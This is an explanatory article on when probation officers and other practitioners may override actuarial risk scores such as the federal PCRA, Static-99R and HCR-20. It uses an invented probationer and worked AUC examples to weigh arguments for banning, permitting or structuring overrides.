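# Overriding risk scores: when practitioners may adjust them up or down, and who must approve

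## How a risk score becomes a decision and where an override enters

A risk score is a number that estimates the chance of a stated outcome, such as a new arrest, harm to a child, or death within a year. A fixed formula or statistical model computes it from recorded facts about a person. Probation officers, child protection workers, judges, police and doctors use these scores. Agencies usually sort the scores into a few risk levels, such as low, moderate and high, and attach a course of action to each level. Many also let the practitioner handling the case replace the level the score produced with another one, and a recorded decision to do this is an override. Researchers and agencies disagree about when practitioners should have this power and who else must agree before they use it. Most of the measured evidence comes from criminal justice and child protection, so conclusions about medicine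 or other fields are less secure.

Probation services adopted risk scores to make officers' judgements more consistent. *The Construction and Validation of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA)* (Johnson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2011) describes how, for most of the 20th century, an officer interviewed the person, read the file and formed an opinion, and a second officer might form a very different one from the same interview. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had published an alternative in 1928, which gave one point for each risk factor present and treated a higher total as a higher risk. Tools that combine their items by a fixed statistical rule like this are called actuarial instruments. They became common in probation from the 1970s, and later ones added circumstances that can change, such as employment, to the fixed facts of a criminal record.

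### From fifteen items to a level

The US federal probation system uses an actuarial instrument, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), for people on probation or under supervision after prison. Its developers used the system's case records on roughly 103,000 people, half to construct the formula and half to check it. They selected 15 factors using a regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of arrest when the other factors stay the same. They then replaced the regression's finely graded weights with a single point for almost every factor. This loses some information, but *The Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA)* (Lowenkamp, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) cites evidence that simple points hold up better in new samples and later years.

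Six of the 15 items concern criminal history: prior arrests, violent offences, a varied pattern of offending, violations during earlier supervision, conduct in prison, and age. Three cover education and work, two cover alcohol and drugs, three cover marital status, family and social support, and one covers the person's attitude to supervision and change. Thirteen items are worth one point each, age is worth up to two and prior arrests up to three, so the score runs from 0 to 18.

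Peter Hale, an invented example, is 58 and on probation for fraud. His risk score is 5: one of the three possible points for prior arrests, and one point each for breaking the conditions of an earlier supervision term, having no job, having an unstable work record and being single.

Cut-offs turn that score into a level. The PCRA's builders chose them by inspecting the data and then testing alternatives. There are four levels partly because the agency wanted a top group small enough to receive most of the services and a bottom group that might receive none. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, studied 58,524 people with PCRA scores, and their figures show what each level meant in practice. The second column below covers everyone by original level, and the columns to its right cover only people who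 kept their original level.

| Level (points) | Share of people | New arrest within 12 months | Officer contacts per month | Received treatment under a probation contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–5) | 35% | 4.0% | 1.1 | 10% |
| Low/moderate (6–9) | 40% | 10.9% | 1.7 | 25% |
| Moderate (10–12) | 19% | 21.0% | 2.5 | 40% |
| High (13 or more) | 6% | 32.0% | 3.3 | 49% |

Hale's 5 points put him in the low-risk level, one point below the low/moderate level, where the arrest rate is nearly three times as high. Each rate is an average over a whole level, so a sixth point does not triple a person's risk. *An Overview of the Expansion of Low-Risk Supervision Standards* (2023), from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, reports that about 8% of people with 6 or 7 points who also met several other conditions, such as having no conviction for a sex offence, had a new arrest within a year.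 The rate was 13 to 14% among people with higher scores in the low/moderate level.

The names of the levels can also be misleading. Two thirds of the people at the high level had no new arrest within the year. Because the low/moderate level is much larger, it included more than twice as many people with a new arrest as the high level did.

Some judgement has already gone into the score by this stage. Officers fill in the items using official records, what the person tells them and their own professional judgement, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018). Court records cannot settle, for example, whether a man is motivated to change. To limit variation between officers, the office requires 16 hours of training and a yearly test. Lowenkamp and colleagues measured agreement by having trained officers from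 three districts score four test cases, with 25 to 31 officers on each. For each case, between 87% and 100% of the officers chose the same risk level. Agreement was high, but three cases had average scores of 13 or more and the fourth was close to zero, so the test did not cover the border where Hale sits. Agreement was lowest, at 87%, for a case whose average score of 13.09 was almost exactly on the cut-off for the high level.

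In 2017 the federal system moved from these four levels to five colour bands, from blue to red, after adding a separate assessment of the risk of violence. A 2024 article in *Federal Probation* still had "red band cases" in its title. The large federal studies of overrides use data from before the change, so their results use the four levels.

### What changes when the officer raises the level

Suppose Hale's sister tells his officer that he is back in daily contact with his partner in the old fraud and that the two are planning a new scheme. The officer now has private information, meaning something known about the case that the score does not use. No PCRA item covers a report of a specific plan. A general worry about bad company would be weaker grounds for an override, because the PCRA's developers tested criminal associates as a factor and found that it added nothing to the prediction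 once the other items were in the model.

The officer therefore proposes to move Hale from low to low/moderate risk. His score remains 5, but the record now holds both the original and the adjusted level, so researchers can later check which was more accurate.

Raising a person's risk level leads to more supervision. In Cohen and colleagues' data from 2012 and 2013, low-risk people whose level was unchanged had 1.1 officer contacts a month. Those whom officers raised by one level had 1.6, and those whom officers raised to high had 3.1. These counts include the officer's conversations with employers, relatives, police and treatment providers as well as meetings with the person, so Hale's employer may also hear from the probation office more often.

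Low-risk people were also more likely to receive treatment if their officers had raised their risk level for reasons particular to the case. The probation office paid at least part of the cost of treatment for 23% of them, compared with about 10% of those with no override. The override probably does not explain the whole gap, because officers often cited drug or alcohol problems when raising the level, and some of those people would presumably have gone to treatment anyway.

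The US Bureau of Justice Assistance, in *Community Supervision*, warns that increasing supervision without a programme to change behaviour can make outcomes worse, because closer monitoring uncovers more misconduct. If the override requires Hale to attend an appointment that a low-risk person would not have, and he misses it, the override has helped to put a violation on his record.

### What counts as an override

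Several other things an officer might do for Hale would look much like an override from outside. If the officer found that the first assessment had missed a drinking problem, the right response would be to correct that item. Hale's score would become 6, and the formula would place him at low/moderate without an override. Corrections and overrides are easy to confuse in practice, and Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, warn that officers who are not allowed to override could instead manipulate item scores to get the level they want. Such changes would not be counted in the override rate, which is the share of assessed cases in which someone changed the risk level.

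A routine reassessment is not an override either. If Hale starts drinking heavily next spring, a new assessment gives him a new score, and that score determines his level. These changes help predict new arrests. Lowenkamp and colleagues found that, among people who began at the moderate level, 38% of those who stayed there were arrested again, compared with 18% of those reassessed as low/moderate and 61% of those reassessed as high.

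An officer can also keep the risk level but depart from the response recommended for it. Many agencies use a grid that matches a person's risk level and the seriousness of a violation to a recommended response. For a minor violation by a low-risk person, the recommended response might be a verbal reprimand or a curfew, and the officer might ask for something stricter. The Bureau of Justice Assistance calls this an override too, which is a common source of confusion, but the person's risk level doesn't change. An officer may also depart from the grid for reasons unrelated to risk, such as when the recommended programme has no free places.

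Agencies do the same for whole groups when they change what a risk level entails. In March 2020 the federal system began to allow low-risk supervision, with less monitoring and fewer restrictions, for people with scores of 6 or 7 who met the further conditions mentioned above. Their scores and levels stayed the same. The federal system estimated that about 12% of everyone under supervision could qualify.

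Lastly, some assessors use structured professional judgement. The assessor rates a list of risk factors, much as a PCRA officer does, but then sets the risk level using judgement rather than a formula. Since no level is computed, there is nothing to override. An assessor who rates few factors as present and still concludes that the risk is high is using the method as its designers intended.

Overrides proper differ in direction and in grounds. An upward override moves the person to a higher level than the score produced, and a downward override to a lower one. A policy override applies an agency rule that requires or permits a change for a listed category of case. The federal list covers people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal histories. A practitioner proposes a discretionary override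 for reasons particular to the case. Hale is in none of the federal categories, so an upward override for him would be discretionary. His officer would have to justify it in writing, and a supervising officer would have to approve it, as with any federal override.

The rules distinguish clearly between policy and discretionary overrides, but the distinction is much less clear in case files. Officers in the 2016 study had recorded 3,121 overrides as discretionary, and Cohen and colleagues found that 45% of these gave a policy reason, such as a sex offence or mental illness. They reclassified those cases as policy overrides, which cut discretionary overrides from about 5.3% of all assessed cases to 2.9%. The 2020 study appears to have kept the officers' classifications, and it reports 5.1%. Most of the difference between the two published figures comes from how the researchers classified the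 cases, rather than from officers using their discretion more often. The overall override rate changed little, from 9.4% in the first study to 10.6% in the second.

### How to read an AUC

To test whether an override improved on the score, researchers usually use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a set of scores or levels predicts an outcome. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome ranked above a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

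With five people one can work it out by hand. Suppose that Hale and four others had these results:

| Person | Score | Level | New arrest within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 11 | Moderate | Yes |
| Hale | 5 | Low | Yes |
| Clark | 8 | Low/moderate | No |
| Diaz | 4 | Low | No |
| Evans | 3 | Low | No |

Pairing each person who had a new arrest with each person who did not gives six pairs. Adams scored higher than Clark, Diaz and Evans, so all three of his pairs are in the right order. Hale scored higher than Diaz and Evans but lower than Clark, so two of his three pairs are in the right order. Five correct pairs out of six give an AUC of 0.83.

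If we compare the same pairs by level instead of score and count a tie as half, Adams still wins his three pairs. Hale ties with Diaz and Evans and loses to Clark, which adds only one, so the AUC falls to 4 out of 6, or 0.67. It falls only because sorting scores into levels discards the differences within each level. A fair test of overrides therefore compares the adjusted levels with the original levels, not with the raw scores.

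If the officer raises Hale to low/moderate, Hale ranks above Diaz and Evans and ties with Clark. The total is then 5.5 out of 6, and the AUC rises to 0.92. If the officer raises Evans instead, Hale ranks below Clark and Evans and ties with Diaz, for a total of 3.5 out of 6, or an AUC of 0.58. An upward override improves the ranking when the person goes on to have the outcome and worsens it otherwise. Raising all five to high would make every pair a tie and lower the AUC to 0.5, however dangerous the group as a whole might be.

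The PCRA's AUC was 0.71 in both the half of the data its developers used to build it and the half they kept to check it. It was 0.78 in a group followed for three to four years, which means that in about 78 of every 100 pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without, the person with the new arrest had the higher score. These figures came from administrative records. In a small trial with 356 people, the AUC was 0.76. Lowenkamp and colleagues call an AUC of 0.70 or more good, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reserves "large" for 0.75 and above. The Office notes that the standard risk factors for a heart attack together reach 0.74 to 0.77.

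An AUC measures only how well an instrument ranks people by risk. Doubling everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged, and it doesn't measure how serious the new offences were or whether the extra supervision helped. It can be used to compare risk levels directly before and after officers adjust them. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the adjusted levels ranked people less well in the federal data.

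There are three main positions on who should settle Hale's level. The first is that the agency should correct mistakes in the items and otherwise leave the level where the score puts it. The second is that the score should inform the officer, who knows the case and should make the final decision. The third is that the officer may change the level, but only for reasons and within limits the agency has written down, and usually with someone else's approval.

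## The case for leaving scores unadjusted

Supporters of the first position would leave Hale at the low level and, at most, record his sister's report beside it. Their case goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl and his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl observed that there are only two ways to turn the facts gathered about a case into a forecast. Grove and Meehl (1996) define the statistical way as using an equation, a graph or a table, and the clinical way as reaching a conclusion "in the head". Either can use any kind of fact. A formula can include an interviewer's impression, as the PCRA does with its rating of a person's attitude to supervision, and a clinician can work from official records alone.

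Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better* that Meehl reviewed 20 studies, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 1957 he asked what clinicians should do when they disagree with a formula. He returned to the question in 1989 with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, and they concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more mistaken changes than correct ones.

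The psychologists Vernon Quinsey, Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Catherine Cormier drew the strictest conclusion. They developed the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial instrument that estimates the risk of new violence. In 1998 they called actuarial methods "too good and clinical judgment too poor" to risk contaminating the first with the second. In a later edition of the same book, they called for "the replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods". Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them and producing the final estimate. An override is a judgement made at the fourth step. The VRAG has rules for all four steps. The Level of Service Inventory, also used with offenders, has rules for the first three, and its developers advise that a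 professional review the result in case some rare fact matters.

The Static-99R, a ten-item instrument for men who have committed sexual offences, has equally strict rules. *Static-99R Coding Rules* (Phenix, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) tells evaluators to follow the scoring rules even when this "feels silly". Evaluators should still look for facts outside the ten items, such as a man's stated intention to harm his victims again, or poor health that limits what he can do. But they must list these facts separately in the report and must not use them to change the score or the reoffending rate that goes with it. The published rates describe people scored by the rules, so a score adjusted by hand no longer corresponds to any group whose rate researchers have measured.

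In *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, Helmus (2021) rejects overrides "under any circumstances". She helped write the Static-99R rules, and Quinsey's group built the VRAG, so some of the firmest opponents of overrides are defending instruments they worked on.

The argument for leaving scores unadjusted assumes that formulas predict better than practitioners on average, and that practitioners cannot reliably tell which cases are exceptions. If both are true, adjustments based on judgement will reduce accuracy over many cases, even though some of them turn out to be right.

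### Whether formulas predict better

Researchers have tested the first premise in many fields. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, in which he counted 136 studies and said clinicians did better than statistical prediction in no more than 5% of them. Many of the other studies could have been ties. In a 2011 court brief on predictions of violence, the American Psychological Association claimed only a "modest advantage" for structured tools.

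The evidence that structured judgements predict offending better than unstructured ones is weaker than its reputation. Viljoen and colleagues examined nine systematic reviews that compared the two, and the 46 studies of unstructured judgement behind them. The reviews favoured structured judgement, but two thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, 89% had serious methodological weaknesses, and none of the reviews directly compared risk tools with unaided judgement. Many of the studies didn't record anyone's predictions. They inferred them from decisions, for example by treating release as a prediction that the person was safe, although a board can have other reasons for releasing someone.

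Two newer experiments, which Viljoen and colleagues also describe, suggest that the tools' advantage over people appears when people don't learn whether their predictions were right. In 2018 Dressel and Farid asked members of the public to make predictions from short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but they were told after each prediction whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues withheld that feedback in 2020, the tools did significantly better than the participants. Practitioners seldom get such feedback, so the second experiment is closer to their situation.

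Skeem and Monahan argue that a group's rate is relevant to judging one person's risk, which some critics deny. They borrow a thought experiment from Grove and Meehl, in which a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and one with five. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, so there is no series of trials to average over, yet he would be foolish to say that it doesn't matter which gun he picks. The critics' objection would also count against the officer's own estimate, which is a forecast about the same uncertain event.

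Some complaints about group rates are sound, though.

Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010), in *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, found that reoffending rates for the same Static-99 score varied widely between samples. Helmus accepts that the percentages attached to each score don't transfer well, although the tools rank people consistently. This variation is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for one man's risk, but it doesn't show that an officer's adjustment would make the figure more accurate. An agency can address the problem by checking the rates among its own cases. The case for using a formula also depends on having a suitable one. For example, nobody has validated an actuarial tool for women who have committed sexual offences, and Helmus considers professional judgement the best option for them.

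### How often an override has to be right

Even if formulas predict better than people on average, that alone doesn't rule out adjusting their scores. A mediocre forecaster could improve on an excellent formula by changing its scores only where they were wrong. Whether adjustments help depends on how well the forecaster picks those cases.

Reversing a score's yes/no predictions increases the number of correct ones only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong. Suppose a score is right about 700 of 1,000 people. If an officer reverses 100 predictions at random, about 70 change from right to wrong and about 30 from wrong to right, so the number correct falls to about 660. If the officer instead picks 100 predictions of which 45 were wrong, which is much better than chance, the number correct still falls, to 690. If 50 were wrong, it stays at 700. In general, if an officer reverses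 *n* predictions and a share *w* of them were wrong, the number of correct predictions changes by *n*(2*w* − 1).

An officer's overrides improve accuracy only if the score is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. Such cases are harder to find when the score is more accurate. The officer must find a group in which errors are more than 1.7 times as common as usual if the score is right 70% of the time, and more than five times as common if it is right 90% of the time.

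An officer's disagreement with a score isn't enough to justify overriding it. For example, if a score is correct for 700 of 1,000 people, and an officer working alone would be correct for 60% whether or not the score is right, the two will disagree on 460 people. The score will be correct for 280 of these and the officer for 180. If the officer overrides the score every time they disagree, the number of correct judgments drops from 700 to 600, the same number the officer would get right alone.

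Risk levels make the test easier to pass, because an officer can raise Hale by one level without predicting that he will be arrested. In the federal data, 4.0% of people who stayed at the low level had a new arrest within a year, compared with 10.9% at low/moderate. For a group of people scored as low risk, low/moderate is the more accurate level if their true arrest rate is above the midpoint of those two rates, about 7.5%. To justify a move straight to high, where the rate was 32.0%, their true rate would have to be above 18%. A one-level change can therefore be justified when the chance of arrest is far below 50%, but the officer still has to find people who are nearly twice as likely to be arrested as others at their level. These calculations treat rating people too high and rating them too low as equally bad, which many agencies would not accept.

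### Whether practitioners can find the exceptions

Helmus doubts that practitioners can pick cases this well, partly because they have little chance to learn how. She cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts can be expected to beat formulas when their field is highly predictable, they have had a lot of practice, and they quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting recidivism meets these conditions poorly. If Hale's officer raises Hale's risk level and no arrest follows, the officer cannot tell whether the extra supervision worked or Hale was not going to reoffend anyway.

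Another reason is that a fact missing from the formula may still duplicate what the formula counts. Skeem and Monahan describe an experiment in which Kroner, Mills and Morgan pooled the items of four established risk tools and drew from them at random to make four new tools. The new tools predicted reoffending as well as the originals, probably because many of the items measure the same few things, such as criminal history and substance abuse. A worrying fact that an officer discovers will often reflect something already in the score.

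Helmus's own example is the number of victims. Evaluators often argue that a score understates a man's risk because he has had many victims who don't appear in his criminal record. But this is normal, since men convicted of sexual offences typically report two to ten times as many victims as their records show. Researchers have also found that the number of separate occasions on which a court sentenced a man for sexual offences predicts reoffending slightly better than the number of charges or convictions. No one has tested whether a count of victims would add anything to existing scores, yet Helmus has seen evaluators give it as much weight as the score itself.

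Rice, Harris and Quinsey (2002), in *The Appraisal of Violence Risk*, write that emotion may influence clinicians' judgements, which might explain why overrides fail. Researchers have tested whether overrides reduce accuracy more directly than they have tested why, and most studies of actual overrides have found that they do. *Years of Predicting Dangerously*, which covers five studies of sexual reoffending, recommends that evaluators generally refrain from adjusting scores.

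### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for an exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the professor's doctor reports that his patient has just broken a leg. Meehl thought no sensible person would stick with the formula. Its builders had left out broken legs because they are so rare that a sample of several hundred people might not include one.

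Several features of a broken-leg case therefore combine to justify an override. The fact is rare, so its absence from the formula doesn't mean that researchers tested it and found it useless, as the PCRA's developers did with criminal associates. Nothing else in the formula indirectly measures it, so an override doesn't count it twice. Anyone can check it, and it keeps the professor at home whatever his age or love of films, for a reason that doesn't depend on a debatable theory of personality. If 95% of people with a newly broken leg stay at home, the formula's "yes" is wrong in 95% of such cases, far above the break-even point of one half. In less clear cases, Meehl thought clinicians should overrule the formula "very, very seldom".

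Hale's case meets only part of this standard. A report of a specific plan for a new fraud is unusual, no PCRA item covers it, and it matters a great deal if true. But the officer knows for certain only that Hale's sister made the report, and she may be mistaken or angry with Hale. If the officer found a newly registered company in the names of Hale and his old partner, the case for an override would be much stronger.

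Opponents of overrides worry that practitioners will see broken legs too often. Skeem and Monahan also warn that clinicians may identify too many "rare" factors. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 predictions in the earlier example involve a genuine broken leg, and the score is wrong in all 10. Officers correct those 10 but also reverse 90 others, chosen no better than at random. The corrections add 10 correct predictions, but the other reversals cause a net loss of about 37, leaving about 673. A complete ban would have kept 700, and a rule allowing overrides only in the genuine cases would have produced 710. The choice between a ban and a narrow exception therefore depends on whether an agency can keep the exception narrow.

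Helmus acknowledges what she calls the truly exceptional case, such as a man who tells the evaluator he plans to reoffend or one with severe mobility impairments. She would leave the score alone and let the fact influence the overall conclusion. This works in a court report, where a judge can read both the score and the other facts. It is harder to apply in probation, where the risk level determines how often an officer sees someone. A fact recorded separately from the score can change supervision only if someone may act on it, and an agency that permits this has allowed something very close to an override.

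### What staff do when they cannot override

A ban on overrides may also lead staff to change the score itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the override as an "escape hatch", and an officer without one could still raise Hale to low/moderate by adding a single point. The PCRA's item on attitude to supervision would be an easy place to add it, because scoring that item takes judgement. The file would then show an ordinary score of 6, without the original risk level for comparison or a written reason that a supervisor could question. Researchers who later used the file to check the formula would be treating the officer's opinion as fact.

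Evidence from Texas shows that people under pressure can score the same items differently. When the state seeks to detain a man as a sexually violent predator, experts for each side may score him on the Static-99. Phenix and colleagues report a study that measured how closely these experts agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.84 between experts for the side seeking detention and 0.95 between experts for the men, but only around 0.60 between experts from opposing sides. But these experts were working for rival parties in court, and whether a ban on overrides would distort scores in a probation office remains a matter of argument.

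Supporters of a ban can answer that the remedy is stricter scoring. The Static-99R normally requires an official record for its five criminal history items and does not accept the man's own account. The National Institute of Corrections' *Can we override specific questions or general risk scores in the WRNA?* lets interviewers using another assessment, the WRNA, change only specially marked answers, and generally only when the official record contradicts what the person said. The interviewer's own impression isn't a good enough reason. Such rules make manipulation harder, but they work best for items about the past. An agency that also scores motivation or family support has to leave more to judgement.

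Staff can also leave the score unchanged but ignore it. Rice and colleagues cite a study of mentally disordered offenders in maximum security, in which clinicians' judgements of risk were not associated with the VRAG score even when they had the score. Rice and colleagues argue that this undermines the claim that clinicians judge risk well enough to be relied on. It also suggests that a ban on changing the official level may have little effect on what people do.

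A law can solve this problem for a single decision. Virginia's law on sexually violent predators specifies the instrument and sets the score a man must reach before the commitment process can continue, according to Skeem and Monahan. Everyday supervision is harder to control this way, because an officer who thinks Hale is dangerous can watch him more closely without changing his level.

### Aims other than accuracy

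A ban on adjusting scores could improve prediction and still make it harder to reduce risk. Skeem and Monahan argue that the right tool depends on the purpose. For a one-off decision about how likely someone is to be violent, they recommend the most efficient predictor. For continuing supervision, they see value in a tool that includes things treatment can change, because a prisoner can follow a parole board's advice to learn job skills but can't change a past assault. *Risk Assessment and Release Decision-Making* similarly argues that people deciding on release should also consider how far treatment has changed the risk and how far conditions in the community could reduce it.

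Opponents of overrides can accept all of this and still leave the score unchanged. Helmus calls the score an important piece of information for managing a case, but not the only one. An agency can give someone more help, or less supervision, without changing the recorded risk. The federal system did this in 2020, when it extended low-risk supervision to some people with 6 or 7 points.

Rice and colleagues are more sceptical about claims that treatment has already lowered someone's risk. People with antisocial personalities are more likely both to drop out of treatment and to reoffend, so completing a programme may reveal little about a man that his history had not already shown. They accept that changes after release can justify short-term adjustments to supervision without calling the original score into question, because these changes help to show when someone might offend rather than who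 is most likely to. By that reasoning, Hale's officer could see him more often for a few weeks while checking his sister's report, and leave his level at low.

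## The case for giving practitioners the final decision

Supporters of the second position would let Hale's officer read the score, weigh the sister's report and settle the level without anyone else's consent. Their professional argument is that a trained person who knows the case can judge it better than a formula can. This depends on how good practitioners' judgement is. Their legal argument is that someone facing a serious decision has a right to have it made by a person who could set the score aside. This argument might hold even if the formula predicted better, because it concerns what an agency owes to Hale.

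### Discretion as a correctional principle

The professional argument has support from Don Andrews and James Bonta, who developed the Level of Service Inventory and did a great deal to spread risk scores in corrections. *Classification for Effective Rehabilitation* (Andrews, Bonta and Hoge, 1990) proposed four principles for deciding which offenders should get which treatment: risk, need, responsivity and "professional override".

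Bonta (1997), in *Offender Rehabilitation*, describes four principles for treating offenders. Under the risk principle, the people most likely to reoffend get the most intensive treatment. Under the need principle, treatment targets problems such as substance abuse, whose improvement is associated with less reoffending, rather than problems such as low self-esteem. The responsivity principle is to choose a method that suits the way the person learns. The fourth principle, which Bonta calls professional discretion, covers people whose characteristics or situation the other three don't adequately address. His example is a man who has sexually abused a child and now has a position caring for children. A general risk tool may score him as low risk because it has no item for his position.

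Most people would want an officer to act on that fact, which is close to Meehl's broken-leg example. But it is an argument for making exceptions, and Bonta did not think practitioners should normally rely on their own forecasts. In the same paper, he wrote that professional judgement "almost always performs poorly in prediction studies" and that any agency trying to reduce reoffending needs at least an actuarial scale.

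Andrews, Bonta and Wormith (2006), in *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment*, defined the discretion principle more narrowly, as permission to depart from the other principles "for stated reasons". They reported that nobody had yet tested it by meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The need principle had much better support by then. Programmes that targeted more of the relevant problems tended to reduce reoffending more, with a correlation of 0.58. *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (2007), a summary of the model, describes it as based on three principles and does not count discretion among them.

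The principle therefore supports the second position less than its name suggests. It began as advice about matching people to treatment, which an officer can often do without changing a risk level. It also comes with a duty to give reasons, which brings it close to the third position.

### Structured professional judgement

The developers of structured professional judgement went further by leaving out any formula for setting the risk level. Their best-known method is the HCR-20, first published in 1995 and used mainly to assess the risk of violence among psychiatric patients and prisoners. Minoudis and colleagues (2025), who include two of its developers, describe it as a set of guidelines for professionals.

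The method has 20 risk factors. Ten concern the past, such as previous violence and employment problems. Five concern the person's present state, such as impulsivity, and five concern future circumstances, such as stress or plans that are unlikely to work. The assessor first rates how far each factor is present. The assessor then considers how much each factor matters for this person, works out why and in what circumstances the person might become violent, and finally sets the overall risk level. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* identifies the middle steps as the main thing an actuarial instrument lacks.

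Hale's case shows why those steps might matter, although the HCR-20 is not meant for fraud. The PCRA gives him a point for having no job, as it would give anyone. Suppose he committed all his frauds while working as a bookkeeper with access to his employers' accounts. Unemployment then removes his usual opportunity, and a new bookkeeping job would be more worrying than none. An assessor using structured professional judgement could note that Hale is out of work and decide that this doesn't raise his risk. The PCRA can't do that, because its point for unemployment reflects an average over tens of thousands of people with all kinds of offences.

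A second argument is that an assessment should tell an officer more than a score can. The officer usually needs to know what might lead Hale to offend and what would prevent it, and a score of 5 shows neither. Douglas, Guy and colleagues (2008), in *HCR-20 Violence Risk Assessment Scheme*, also made the practical argument that busy professionals cannot be expected to calculate complicated weighted equations. That argument is much weaker now because software can do the calculations, and the PCRA's one-point items are easy to add up without it.

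The argument about relevance is the most serious, but it shows only that a formula can miss something, not that an assessor will notice it. The story about the bookkeeper is plausible, but so is the opposite one, in which a man without wages returns to the one way he knows of getting money. With enough cases, researchers could test which is true of people convicted of fraud and change the formula to match. Until then, the officer is choosing between two stories without that evidence. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, a sharp critique of the method, criticises it for encouraging narrative fallacies, in which a coherent account of someone's behaviour seems more reliable than it is.

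### How well the final judgement predicts

Researchers can test the last step of the HCR-20, in which the assessor chooses a risk level, by adding up the item ratings as an actuarial tool would and comparing the total with that level. Douglas and colleagues list several studies that reported both. In one of them, *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, researchers rated 100 people whom courts had found not guilty because of a mental disorder and who later returned to the community. The table gives results from four such comparisons. A value of 1 for agreement between raters is perfect, and where the table shows a range, the AUC varied with the outcome measured.

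| Sample | AUC of added-up ratings | AUC of final judgement | Agreement on total | Agreement on final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 forensic patients | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 100 forensic patients | 0.67–0.70 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 169 forensic patients | 0.61 | 0.70 | not listed | not listed |
| 188 people in corrections | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

The assessors' final judgement ranked people slightly worse than simply adding up their ratings in two samples, and as well or better in the others. Judgement therefore did not consistently make the ranking worse, but overall it did no better than addition. The assessors also agreed with each other less about the risk level than about the total score.

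Two larger reviews, both summarised by Palo Alto University, found similar results. Laura Guy's 2008 meta-analysis of 113 studies found that structured professional judgement predicted about as well as actuarial instruments, particularly when researchers used the final judgement instead of the total score. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 73 samples, Seena Fazel and colleagues found that the type of instrument made no significant difference. *Predictive validity of SVR-20, RSVP, HCR-20* (2025), published in the *Journal of Sexual Aggression*, followed men convicted of sexual offences across a whole country, using assessments from ordinary practice. The clinicians' overall ratings had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80 for violent reoffending, within the range of 0.67 to 0.85 for all the measures tested.

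There are two reasons to be cautious about this literature. First, Nathan and colleagues, in *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, found that 92% of the 191 studies of the method's second version relied on added-up ratings. Most of the evidence that the HCR-20 works therefore comes from using it as a points scale, which its developers advise against. Second, studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did, according to a 2013 analysis by Jay Singh and colleagues cited by Palo Alto University. This problem also affects actuarial tools, but it is relevant here because Guy and Douglas have both worked closely with the HCR-20.

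Even taken at face value, these results do not show that practitioners should be free to override a score. An HCR-20 assessor has no computed level to react to, whereas Hale's officer starts with a level of low and decides whether to change it. These are different tasks and may lead to different mistakes. Someone who has spent an hour rating 20 factors has also considered the case more systematically than someone who simply finds a score surprising.

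### What the comparison with unaided judgement supports

Supporters of structured professional judgement also argue that it is far better than unstructured judgement. Of the six meta-analyses that Viljoen and colleagues examined in 2021, five found that structured judgements predicted at least one type of offending significantly better than unstructured ones, and the sixth found a difference in the same direction. But the reviewers counted actuarial tools, structured professional judgement and statistical models built only for research as "structured", so these results provide little evidence about who should make the final decision.

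The studies behind those reviews may also have made unaided practitioners look worse than they are. Only 12 of the 46 studies compared unstructured judgement with a risk tool in the same sample. Researchers made all the structured ratings purely for research, while 84% of the unstructured judgements came from real practice. A clinician who thinks a patient is dangerous will usually try to prevent the violence, and if that works, the prediction will look wrong.

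Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, filled the most important of these gaps. They gathered 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. This is good evidence against leaving officers to work without a tool, but it doesn't support giving them the final decision, because the result concerns the tools' total scores.

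A 2009 review by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, which addressed the disputed question more directly, found that actuarial tools improved on unaided judgement by more than structured professional judgement did, although few studies had compared the two directly. That fits poorly with the finding that the type of instrument makes no difference. The safest reading is that the two approaches predict violence in general about equally well and that actuarial tools may have an advantage for sexual offending.

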